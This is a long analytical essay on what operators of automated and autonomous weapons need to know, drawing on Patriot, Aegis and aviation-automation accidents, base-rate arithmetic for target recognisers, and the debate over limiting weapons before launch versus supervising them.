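On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery guarding the air base there never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a US General Accounting Office investigation for Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

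When the radar detected an object with a Scud's characteristics, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict the region of sky where it would appear a moment later, called the range gate. The system then ignored everything outside the gate and treated an object that appeared inside it as a confirmed Scud.

The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. For the prediction, the computer had to convert that count into seconds, and it could hold only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the computer lost about a ten-millionth of a second on every tick. The error grew for as long as the computer stayed on:

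| Running time | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.0034 seconds | 7 metres |
| 8 hours | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 hours | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres |
| 100 hours | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres |

The gate shifts by the clock error multiplied by the target's speed, which is about 2,000 metres per second in these figures. Patriot officials told the GAO that the system would lose a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours of running. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

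Patriot's designers expected it to be used against Soviet aircraft in Europe, where it would move often and run for only a few hours in each place. In Saudi Arabia, the batteries stayed in one place for long periods to defend against missiles that flew two and a half times as fast as the targets the designers had planned for.

The Army learned of the problem two weeks before the attack. Israeli crews had fitted data recorders to their Patriots, and on 11 February they reported a 20% shift after eight hours. American commanders had decided against recorders, fearing that one might shut the system down. Army officials assumed that other crews did not run their batteries that long. They corrected the software anyway and released the new version on 16 February, but they did not use the Israeli figures to work out when a battery would stop tracking. This needed only a simple calculation, since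 at the reported rate the shift would reach 50% after 20 hours.

On 21 February, Patriot officials warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but they did not specify how long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after a Scud missile struck a barracks there.

A crew could have cleared the error by switching the computer off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds. An instruction to restart every few hours would have been enough, although nobody can say whether the battery would then have destroyed this particular Scud. The case supports Wood's view that operators can leave the mechanism to engineers, provided that the engineers turn what they know into a numerical limit. A little knowledge of the mechanism might also have made up for the vague warning, because a crew that knew the error grew from the moment the computer was switched on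 could have worked out the remedy without being told.

### A Tornado that looked like a missile

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

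As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic identification query and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men on board the Tornado.

The computer had applied its criteria correctly, but they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide rather than the few that Iraq might own, and were broad enough to include a descending Tornado. The crew had completed their training, but it had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats and spent little time on false alarms. The inquiry judged that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the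 aircraft as its path changed. Knowing this would have given them a reason to wait, though waiting is dangerous when the target may be a real missile.

The Tornado's crew also did not know that their identification transponder had failed, most likely because it lost power. The cockpit gave no warning of the failure. Procedures existed for flying home without a working transponder, but a crew who thought theirs was working had no reason to follow them.

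The battery also lacked information. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. It had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was cut off from wider information, not that it fired by itself.

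US Central Command's investigation attributed the misidentification to the transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story. The British inquiry listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. The longer list is more useful for judging what operators need to know, because transponders will always fail occasionally, and the other factors determined how a crew would interpret a missing transponder signal.

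### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and took part in the Army's later study of the shootings, describes how they tried to get one. The batteries stayed in automatic mode, but their crews kept the launchers on standby, which prevented the system from firing.

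On 2 April, radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the predicted position, it switched on its seeker, found no missile, and homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18. It killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to his aircraft carrier.

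This is a case of mode confusion, in which a person acts as if a system were in one mode when it is in another. Readying a launcher in semi-automatic mode does not commit anyone to firing, but in automatic mode, with a target on the screen, it amounts to an order to fire. The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. The precaution had made the confusion more dangerous because it turned a routine preparation into the last step before a launch.

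Investigators and Hawley disagree about blame. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley considers that hindsight and says the crews in both shootings did what the Army had trained them to do. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports a harsher official finding, that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, but the published summary gave no details.

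In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding traces the false track to interference between Patriot radars. When the radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could combine into the path of a missile that was not there, much as two Phantoms with similar radar frequencies could interfere with a Sparrow missile. A crew needs to know that a neighbouring battery can put a false missile on its screen, but it doesn't need to know the radar theory behind it.

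Patriot's automatic mode was also used in conditions far from those its designers had in mind. Hawley learned from one of the manufacturer's engineers that its logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft fly. Patriot works much lower, in crowded airspace, and early studies found its automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft. The Army's first instructions told crews not to use it. After Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991, the Army came to rely on the automatic mode, while training crews less and staffing them with less experienced soldiers. Hawley had warned of the danger in an unpublished paper in 1992.

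### The work that automation leaves to people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why more automation can make an operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they can specify in advance, which leaves operators with the rare and hardest cases and without the routine work that gave them practice. When something goes wrong, a person who has controlled nothing for hours has to take over, often with rusty skills and little idea of what led up to the problem. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

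Checking the machine is no easier. If designers use a computer because it can decide faster and with more information than a person, the operator cannot verify each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, which requires an independent idea of what an acceptable result would be.

Hawley quotes an email in which the general who asked for the Army's Patriot study described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley thinks people are very poor at this kind of supervision and that it is unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably. On this view, an automated weapon with a badly trained crew has no supervision, even if the rules require human control.

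Hawley also says that operators often need deep knowledge of a complex system, including how its algorithms determine what it does. This directly challenges Wood's view that predicting a weapon's behaviour is enough. But the remedies Hawley describes are closer to Wood's position, because they rely on what crews can learn from the system's behaviour. Hawley wants crews to practise on difficult cases until they learn when to trust the system, and since 2003 the Army has taught trainees to query the computer to confirm or reject its classifications. Hawley reports that in tests of later Patriot software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003 when events departed from the script.

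Air France flight 447 closely fits Bainbridge's argument. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked its speed sensors for about a minute. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, slowed, stalled and fell into the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

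The French accident investigators reported in 2012 that the crew never identified the stall. The pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, since the autopilot normally flew the plane at that height.

The stall warning made matters worse. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the computers treated the measurements as invalid at very low indicated speeds. Lowering the nose was the right thing to do, but when the pilot did so, the measurements became valid and the warning started again. A pilot who did not know this could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

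### A function that pilots had not heard of

The Air France crew at least knew about the systems they were using, but the pilots of the first Boeing 737 MAX to crash had never been told about the software they failed to counteract.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted farther forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with MCAS, a function that brought the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the pilots corrected the movement with the switches on their controls, MCAS could start again five seconds later.

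Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and training, and the US aviation regulator, the FAA, agreed to this. Boeing expected a faulty MCAS to look like any other "runaway stabiliser", for which 737 pilots already had a drill that ended with using two switches to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. If the drill worked whatever the cause, the pilots would not need to know the cause. This reasoning resembles the argument that operators need not know how their system works.

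On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The same fault had appeared on the aircraft's previous flight, but that crew used the cut-out switches, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely. The crew of flight 610 did not find this solution. A stall warning shook the captain's control column, and the two pilots' speed and height readings disagreed. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed over to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

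Indonesian investigators concluded that the lack of information about MCAS had made it harder for the crew to respond. The drill also described a stabiliser that moved continuously, whereas MCAS moved it for a few seconds, stopped when the pilots intervened, and then began again. Boeing's argument failed because the drill could replace knowledge of the mechanism only if pilots could recognise when to use it, and they had no description of the behaviour they would see.

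After the crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots about the symptoms and the procedure for responding to them. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had the same fault and used the cut-out switches. But the engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was by then flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. When they restored electrical power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. The crew knew what the system was doing but lacked the time or strength to stop it, which shows a limit to what any kind of operator knowledge can achieve.

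### When the data were right

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes, an Aegis ship, mistook Iran Air flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The incident is often discussed alongside the Patriot cases, but the error arose differently. The Navy's Fogarty report found that Aegis had given the crew accurate data showing the airliner climbing, but some of them reported that it was descending toward the ship.

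On this account, the crew needed to read the aircraft's height correctly in the four minutes between its appearance on radar and the decision to fire, not to know more about how Aegis could fail. Investigators blamed stress and "scenario fulfilment", the tendency to see what one expects, in this case an Iranian attack.

Ding puts more of the blame on the design. The display showed an aircraft's height but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer with combat experience on ships carrying earlier systems, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator to show the change in height. Someone may instead have mistaken the shrinking distance to the aircraft for its height.

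A later reconstruction by a naval officer, Kristen Ann Dotterway, suggests that the crew, like the operators in the other cases, may not have known something about how their system behaved, in this case that Aegis could change the number it uses to label a track by itself. The airliner was number 4474 until the system combined its data with another ship's and apparently gave the airliner a different number without alerting the crew. The old number passed to a US Navy aircraft that was descending to land on a carrier far away. Anyone who then asked for the height of 4474 would have received the Navy aircraft's height instead of the airliner's. The evidence does not settle which explanation is right.

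### The Gettysburg and its own jets

The USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, made a similar mistake in the Red Sea on the night of 21–22 December 2024. It fired at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets that were coming in to land. The crew of the first jet watched the missile turn toward them and ejected before it struck. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), citing the Navy's investigation, reports that the cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

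That evening the carrier's aircraft had attacked the Houthis, the Iran-backed group that controls much of Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the Navy expected. People on the Gettysburg thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared as "unknown" rather than "friendly", and the crew mistook them for cruise missiles.

Electronic identification and a data link that shares positions among ships and aircraft should have prevented this. Both had been failing on and off for weeks, and the link had been down for about three hours earlier that evening. The investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that both were working. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, several members of the crew knew the identification system often failed, but those on watch did not know it was failing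 at that moment. The crew had done a poor job of reporting the faults up the chain of command. The Navy later found that the software fault behind the identification problem affected ships across the fleet, and it has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis software since the shooting.

The missing fact was much the same as in the Tornado case 21 years earlier. A correct reply to an identification query is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but no reply may mean that the aircraft is hostile, that its transponder has failed, or that the ship that sent the query has a fault. A crew that knows its own equipment is currently unreliable can give a missing reply less weight, even without understanding the software.

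In this case a person chose to fire, rather than an automatic mode. The investigators held the captain responsible and called the decision "wrong when measured against the totality of information available". The Navy removed the captain from command about a month later. The investigators also found that the cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, so its crew had little chance to learn the group's habits. The ability to intervene did not help much either, because the officer on watch gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes after a voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us".

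Official accounts of two friendly-fire cases from 2026 so far contain little about what anyone knew. In March, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the shooting to Kuwaiti "air defenses". Unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* say that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. If so, the accident may not have involved a ground-based system. Associated Press' *F-16 crashed in the Mideast after ‘incorrect targeting’ by another US aircraft* (2026) reports that a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December after what the military calls "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. The pilot survived, and the investigation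 continues.

### How rare are these accidents?

A list of accidents makes a technology look dangerous because it leaves out routine use. Crews use autopilots and air defences every day without incident, and nobody files reports on the uneventful days. The best figures for comparing failures with routine use come from the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of Pentagon advisers that reviewed Patriot's role in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

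Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days over an area with about 60 Patriot units. Patriot units shot down two of those aircraft, roughly one for every 20,000 sorties. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy battery. Patriot batteries also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles hurt anyone or damaged anything. The board called Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". It noted that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen eventually.

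The same figures look much worse to an operator. Of the eleven engagements, nine were of real missiles and two were of friendly aircraft, so 18% were mistakes. Ding gives 3 in 12, but that includes the battery that an American pilot attacked. With only eleven cases, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 50%. The share of mistaken engagements can be high even when errors per flight are rare, because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, a classification error that affects one flight in 20,000 still produces two friendly aircraft mistaken for missiles for every nine real missiles.

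A commander deciding whether to deploy Patriot would care about the rate per sortie, but a crew looking at a missile symbol needs to know how often such symbols are wrong. The Army had trained its crews to trust the symbols. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control and changes to the displays, software and training.

Tighter control can also weaken a defence. After the second shooting, the US Air Force required Patriot crews to get its approval before firing, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can give approval. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Hawley still supports automatic operation against large missile attacks.

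A low failure rate per use can also add up to a large expected loss. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the 737 MAX fleet would suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected MCAS. Because those crashes would be spread over decades of flights, the risk to any one passenger was tiny. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the Ethiopian crash followed about three months later.

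Counts of accidents also leave out mistakes that someone caught in time. Hawley mentions reports of close calls with Patriot's automatic mode in 1991, and Ding writes that pilots in 2003 feared flying near Patriot batteries because the radars locked onto them so often. Air Force Times reports more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack Navy forces in the Red Sea before the Gettysburg fired on friendly jets. That gives some idea of the strain on the crews, but not of how often a ship mistook a friendly aircraft for a threat but realised before firing.

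## What changes when the weapon finds its own target?

A Javelin gunner who has identified a tank mainly needs to know whether the missile will reach it. An operator who sends a weapon to search an area needs to know much more, because the weapon will compare everything it detects there with its stored target types. The operator has to consider what is in the area, what might arrive before the search ends, and which of those things the weapon could misidentify as a target.

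Engineers can supply only part of this knowledge. They can test how often a weapon mistakes a bulldozer for a tank, but they can't predict how many bulldozers will be working in a particular valley on a given day.

### How a 99% accurate weapon can be wrong half the time

An invented example shows why the number of other objects matters so much. Suppose a weapon's recogniser, the software that compares objects with stored target types, accepts 95% of real targets and wrongly accepts 1% of other vehicles. The search area contains 2 enemy missile launchers and 200 other vehicles. On average, the recogniser accepts:

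- 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 launchers
- 200 × 0.01 = 2 other vehicles

About half of the vehicles it accepts (2 out of 3.9, or 51%) are therefore mistakes. Yet it classifies 199.9 of the 202 vehicles correctly, so its makers could truthfully call it 99% accurate. Nearly all of that accuracy comes from ignoring vehicles it should ignore.

The general formula is:

**share of mistakes = (others × false acceptance rate) ÷ (others × false acceptance rate + targets × true acceptance rate)**

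An operator can get the two rates from test reports, but has to estimate the numbers of targets and other objects for each mission. In the next table, the recogniser stays the same and only the contents of the search area change.

| Search area | Targets | Other objects | Targets accepted | Others accepted | Share of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole district | 2 | 200 | 1.9 | 2 | 51% |
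| A quarter of the district, known to contain both targets | 2 | 50 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 21% |
| A quarter of the district, picked at random | 0.5 on average | 50 | 0.48 | 0.5 | 51% |
| Almost empty sea | 2 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| Whole district, after the targets have left | 0 | 200 | 0 | 2 | 100% |

Making the search area smaller always reduces the number of mistaken attacks, but it reduces the share of attacks that are mistakes only if the operator knows roughly where the targets are. If the targets have already left, every attack is a mistake, however small the area is.

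These figures are based on having enough weapons to attack everything the recogniser accepts. A single weapon that attacks the first match it meets would do slightly better in the whole district, hitting the wrong vehicle about 45% of the time.

A better recogniser would help, but engineers would need to cut the false acceptance rate from 1% to 0.05% to bring mistakes down to 5% of attacks in the whole district. By the rule of three, they would then have to test the recogniser on about 6,000 different harmless vehicles, without a single false acceptance, to be confident that they had succeeded.

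An average error rate can also hide a pattern. One recogniser might accept 1% of every kind of vehicle, more or less at random. If 2 of the 200 vehicles are bulldozers, another might have the same false acceptance rate by accepting both bulldozers and none of the others. The second is much easier to use responsibly, because the operator can check whether there is a building site nearby.

### How much freedom do these weapons have?

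Target-searching weapons work within limits on area, time and target type, but those limits vary enormously from one weapon to another.

The CBU-105 has the least freedom to select targets. Its 40 skeets cover an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet and strike within seconds of their release. The crew has already chosen a group of vehicles, so it mainly needs to know whether anything else is in that area.

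CAPTOR, the moored torpedo, stayed in one place and waited for a submarine to pass. Work thinks the risk of an unintended attack was extremely low, for three reasons. There are no civilian objects deep under the sea, the weapon did not target surface ships, and friendly submarine crews would know where the minefields were and avoid them. Only the second reason concerns the weapon itself. The first concerns where it was used, and the third depends on every friendly submarine having an accurate chart.

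The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s, searched a much larger area. A crew fired it toward a ship's estimated position. If it found nothing there, it flew a search pattern covering everywhere the ship could have gone at full speed since the launch. In half an hour, a ship moving at 30 knots can travel 15 nautical miles in any direction, which gives a circle of about 700 square nautical miles to search. After an hour, the circle covers about 2,800. Doubling the delay quadruples the area, and with it the number of fishing boats and tankers that the missile is likely to meet. The Navy never used this missile in combat and no longer has it in service.

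Engineers developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers, whose crews would fire and then hide. It could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its stored target types. That is about 2,300 times the area a CBU-105 covers. The 200 harmless vehicles in the invented example would average only about three per square mile over that area.

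LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Work says Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially in longer or wider searches. A data link could have let an operator check each target, but it would have raised the cost and created weaknesses an enemy could exploit. Work presents the decision as evidence that the US military will give up a promising weapon if it is too risky. The decision also shows that passing tests may not be enough for a searching weapon, since a test range cannot contain everything the weapon might meet in use.

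Harpy, the radar-hunting munition that can circle for nine hours, has unusually distinctive targets because few other things transmit like a radar. But a correctly identified radar may still be a bad target. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the department's autonomy directive, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that a radar could be on top of a school or a hospital. He was describing ordinary radar-homing missiles, which pilots fire at radars they believe are legitimate targets. Someone launching a Harpy has even less chance to check what is under the radar. Horowitz still considers such weapons a great improvement on the area bombing of the Second World War.

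### Why Britain added a laser to Brimstone

The Royal Air Force wanted Brimstone, an air-launched anti-tank missile, for a war against massed Soviet armour. Each missile's radar uses a short wavelength to produce a detailed image, which software compares with stored target types. In one mode, the crew chooses a target before firing. In another, according to CSIS, the missile flies to a designated "kill box" beyond the crew's sight and searches it for vehicles to attack.

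That mode suited a battlefield where nearly every vehicle was a tank or a troop carrier. But Brimstone entered service in 2005, when the RAF was operating over Iraq and would soon be fighting in Afghanistan, where insurgents drove the same kinds of vehicles as everyone else. Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* points out that a school bus full of children looks much the same on radar as a pickup truck full of fighters. British rules of engagement required a person to watch the target until impact, which ruled out fire-and-forget use. FlightGlobal reported that the missile's radar seeker and fire-and-forget use had been a challenge for planners since it entered service.

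In 2007 the RAF asked for Brimstone to have a seeker that follows a laser spot, in addition to its radar. The new version, Dual Mode Brimstone, entered service in December 2008. The laser lets a person guide the missile instead of leaving it to search for its own target, and the aircrew can watch the target until impact. The missile can also combine the laser with its radar to follow a fast vehicle.

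The RAF kept the radar-only mode. On 15 September 2011, after NATO found a large concentration of Libyan armoured vehicles near Sebha, RAF Tornados fired about two dozen Brimstones in one salvo, with each missile's radar guiding it to a separate target. Observers saw seven or eight vehicles burning. The manufacturer's data sheet, MBDA's *Brimstone* (2018), still lists both fire-and-forget attacks and an operator-in-the-loop capability "to meet restrictive rules of engagement".

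Brimstone's best-known statistic, a hit rate of about 98% from more than 120 missiles, also comes from the RAF's Libyan campaign. Until the Sebha attack, crews had fired the missiles one at a time with laser guidance, so the figure mostly measures how often Brimstone hit a target that a person had already picked out. It is weak evidence about the kill-box mode and can't be used to estimate the false acceptance rate in the formula above.

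### Missiles that hit ships nobody had chosen

Even when the crew has chosen a target, a missile whose seeker switches on late in the flight must find that target by itself. Two anti-ship missile attacks show what can happen if something else is near the target.

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine jets each fired an Exocet, a French-built missile with a radar seeker, at a group of British ships. The missiles sank the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a container ship carrying helicopters and supplies for the British landing. Twelve men died, according to Royal Museums Greenwich. A defence minister later told Parliament that the missiles had failed to find a warship and locked onto the *Atlantic Conveyor*, "which was at the edge of their search area" (Hansard, 1983).

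The most detailed reconstruction is *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?* by Brooks (2022), who served on the ship as an officer. In this account, the pilots' radar showed two large ships behind a smaller one. They selected the largest, probably the aircraft carrier *Hermes*, fired from about 30 miles away and turned for home. The missiles covered about 10 miles a minute, and their seekers switched on about 5 miles from the carrier's expected position, half a minute before impact.

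By then the smaller ship, the frigate *Ambuscade*, had fired chaff, a cloud of metal strips that reflects radar. Brooks thinks the missiles probably locked onto chaff for a moment, flew through it and then had to find a new target. *Hermes* was pointing straight at them, which made its radar echo smaller, and was trailing chaff. The *Atlantic Conveyor* had no chaff launchers and, on orders from *Hermes*, was turning side-on. Brooks suspects that the order was garbled and that the ship was meant to turn 40 degrees to port rather than to a compass heading of 040.

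Accounts differ on whether the pilots had aimed at *Hermes* or *Ambuscade*, but nobody suggests they had chosen the *Atlantic Conveyor*. They had picked a target, as the crew of a semi-autonomous weapon should, but British countermeasures left their missiles to search for one themselves in the last few seconds. The ship was carrying military cargo, so Argentina still gained from the mistake. But a merchant vessel with no part in the war could have returned the same large radar echo.

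The crew of the Iranian frigate *Jamaran* knew far more about what lay in front of their missile. On 10 May 2020, during an exercise in the Gulf of Oman, they fired a Noor anti-ship missile at a practice target that the support ship *Konarak* had just placed. The missile hit the *Konarak* instead, killing at least 19 sailors and injuring 15 (Dahlgren, *Iran Sinks Warship, Kills 19 in Friendly Fire Incident*, 2020). DW's *Iran missile strikes own ship* (2020) quotes Iranian state television as saying that the ship had not moved far enough from the target. StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2020) adds that the missile's radar homed in on the *Konarak* because it was larger than the floating target.

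This explanation fits the way such seekers work, but the public evidence for it is thin. DefenseMirror's *Iranian Vessel Exploded Due to Failed Mine-laying, Not Hit by Missile* reports an unnamed source's rival claim that the *Konarak* blew up while laying mines and that Iran invented the missile story to hide this. If the official version is right, the only thing the crews needed to know about the missile's behaviour was how far a large ship must be from a small target before anyone fires. They also needed to know where the *Konarak* was at that moment.

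### Can limits set before launch replace supervision?

Some critics of autonomous weapons want a person to control each individual attack. In a later paper than the one on explainability, Wood (2026) argues that people can keep meaningful control of an unsupervised weapon as long as they restrict it properly beforehand. When a combatant sends a weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in one map square, the weapon is carrying out the combatant's decision.

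Wood describes several layers of restriction. The first is the hardware, since a weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Operators can then limit where and when the weapon is used. Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon with radar, sound and vibration sensors, which can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Its operators could keep it away from farmland, or use it there only at night, when farmers are at home but enemy tanks are still out.

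The last layer is the definition of the target. Operators can require a match from several sensors before the weapon attacks, list markings that rule out a strike on anything bearing them, or raise the confidence it needs. They also have to adapt these settings to the ground. For instance, tanks on soft soil may cause little vibration, so a weapon that required a vibration match might never attack.

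Suppose two sensors each accept 95% of tanks and wrongly accept 1% of other vehicles, and the weapon attacks only if both agree. If their mistakes are unrelated, the weapon accepts about 90% of tanks but only 0.01% of other vehicles. In the district with 200 other vehicles, the expected number of mistakes falls from 2 with one sensor to 0.02 with both. But a bulldozer is heavy and loud, so the radar and the sound sensor may both wrongly accept it. An extra sensor helps most when it detects a feature of the target that look-alikes lack.

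Work also opposes requiring operators to supervise these weapons. Watching a single CBU-105 would take 40 operators, one for each skeet, and each would have only seconds to act. Work warns that such a rule could push commanders toward unguided weapons, which might kill more civilians. A US Army War College monograph (2026) likewise urges the Pentagon to define the human judgement it expects throughout the engagement, rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating a weapon.

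The accidents with supervised air defences support part of this argument, because a person who could have intervened often failed to do so in time. A carefully chosen search area may well protect civilians better than a tired operator with ten seconds to intervene. But such limits are better only if the people who set them know the area well and have time to think.

### When the scene changes after launch

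Limits depend on what the operator believes at launch, and the facts may change before the weapon attacks. Wood accepts this but replies that it is true of every weapon, and that people control their weapons without ever fully controlling the outcome. Circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air, and a soldier who throws a grenade into a building cannot be certain who is inside.

The reply is fair but incomplete, because the length of the delay matters. A Javelin takes 14 seconds to fly 2,000 metres, and in that time a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 200 metres. A Harpy can stay in the air for nine hours, long enough for the same car to arrive from 450 kilometres away. A Javelin gunner can see most of what might enter the scene, whereas a Harpy's operator has to predict it. Wood says that precautions will probably need to become more extensive as the time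 and distance between launch and impact increase. One sensible rule for a searching weapon would be to end the search before unexpected traffic could reach the area.

Supervision can help when the scene changes, because a person who sees a bus arrive can call off the attack. Brimstone shows that supervision can work when a crew fires a few missiles at targets the crew can see. It is much harder when weapons fly beyond radio range or an enemy jams the link, which is when armed forces most want weapons that search by themselves.

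### What no signature can show

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, former US Army Ranger platoon leader Ray Ramos (2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire. The platoon fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

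Ramos thinks AI might have helped by combining the reports and pointing out contradictions, but opposes letting a machine make the final decision in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. A person at an upstairs window could be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot. Soldiers try to work out a person's intent from the person's behaviour and surroundings. Ramos argues that a computer compares pixels with statistical patterns and produces a probability, and that more data or computing power will not turn that into judgement.

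The firefight story is awkward evidence for this conclusion, because an experienced leader with plenty of context still made the wrong call. In the analysis that Work cites, people also made most of the misidentifications that killed civilians in Afghanistan. If all that matters is who makes fewer mistakes, machines could one day test better than people, even where Ramos now trusts people more.

The examples of the child and the window are harder to answer than questions about error rates, because whether an attack is lawful can depend on facts that don't show in a target's shape, heat or sound. Even a perfect tank recogniser would accept a tank whose crew was trying to surrender, and a perfect radar detector would accept a radar on a hospital roof. The 95% in the worked example refers to real launchers, whether or not it would be right to attack them at that moment. Wood's limits can deal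 with this problem only indirectly, by keeping the weapon away from places where such situations are likely.

The two sides are closer than they appear. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, and Wood says that some systems and some situations will rule out their use. Blaze Media's *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare* (2026), an opinion column, proposes setting different rules for the same weapon in different places, using orders air-defence crews already know. "Weapons free" allows attacks on anything not identified as friendly, "weapons tight" only on targets identified as hostile, and "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a specific order. The column would allow "weapons free" or "weapons tight" against warships in the Taiwan Strait during a declared conflict, but would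 impose "weapons hold" in central Tehran, so that a person authorises each attack.

Even the easy case rests on the assumption that civilian ships would stay out of the strait. The *Atlantic Conveyor* was a merchant ship sailing within a few miles of two aircraft carriers. The difficult cases lie between the two extremes. On a road at night that carries both military convoys and a few farm lorries, for example, a commander may have only a rough idea of the numbers that go into the formula.

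Limits are easiest to defend when the target is an object that civilians do not own, such as a submarine, and hardest when it is a person, because a fighter and a civilian can have the same signature. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (December 2026) calls for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

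## What changes when the weapon's behaviour was learned from data?

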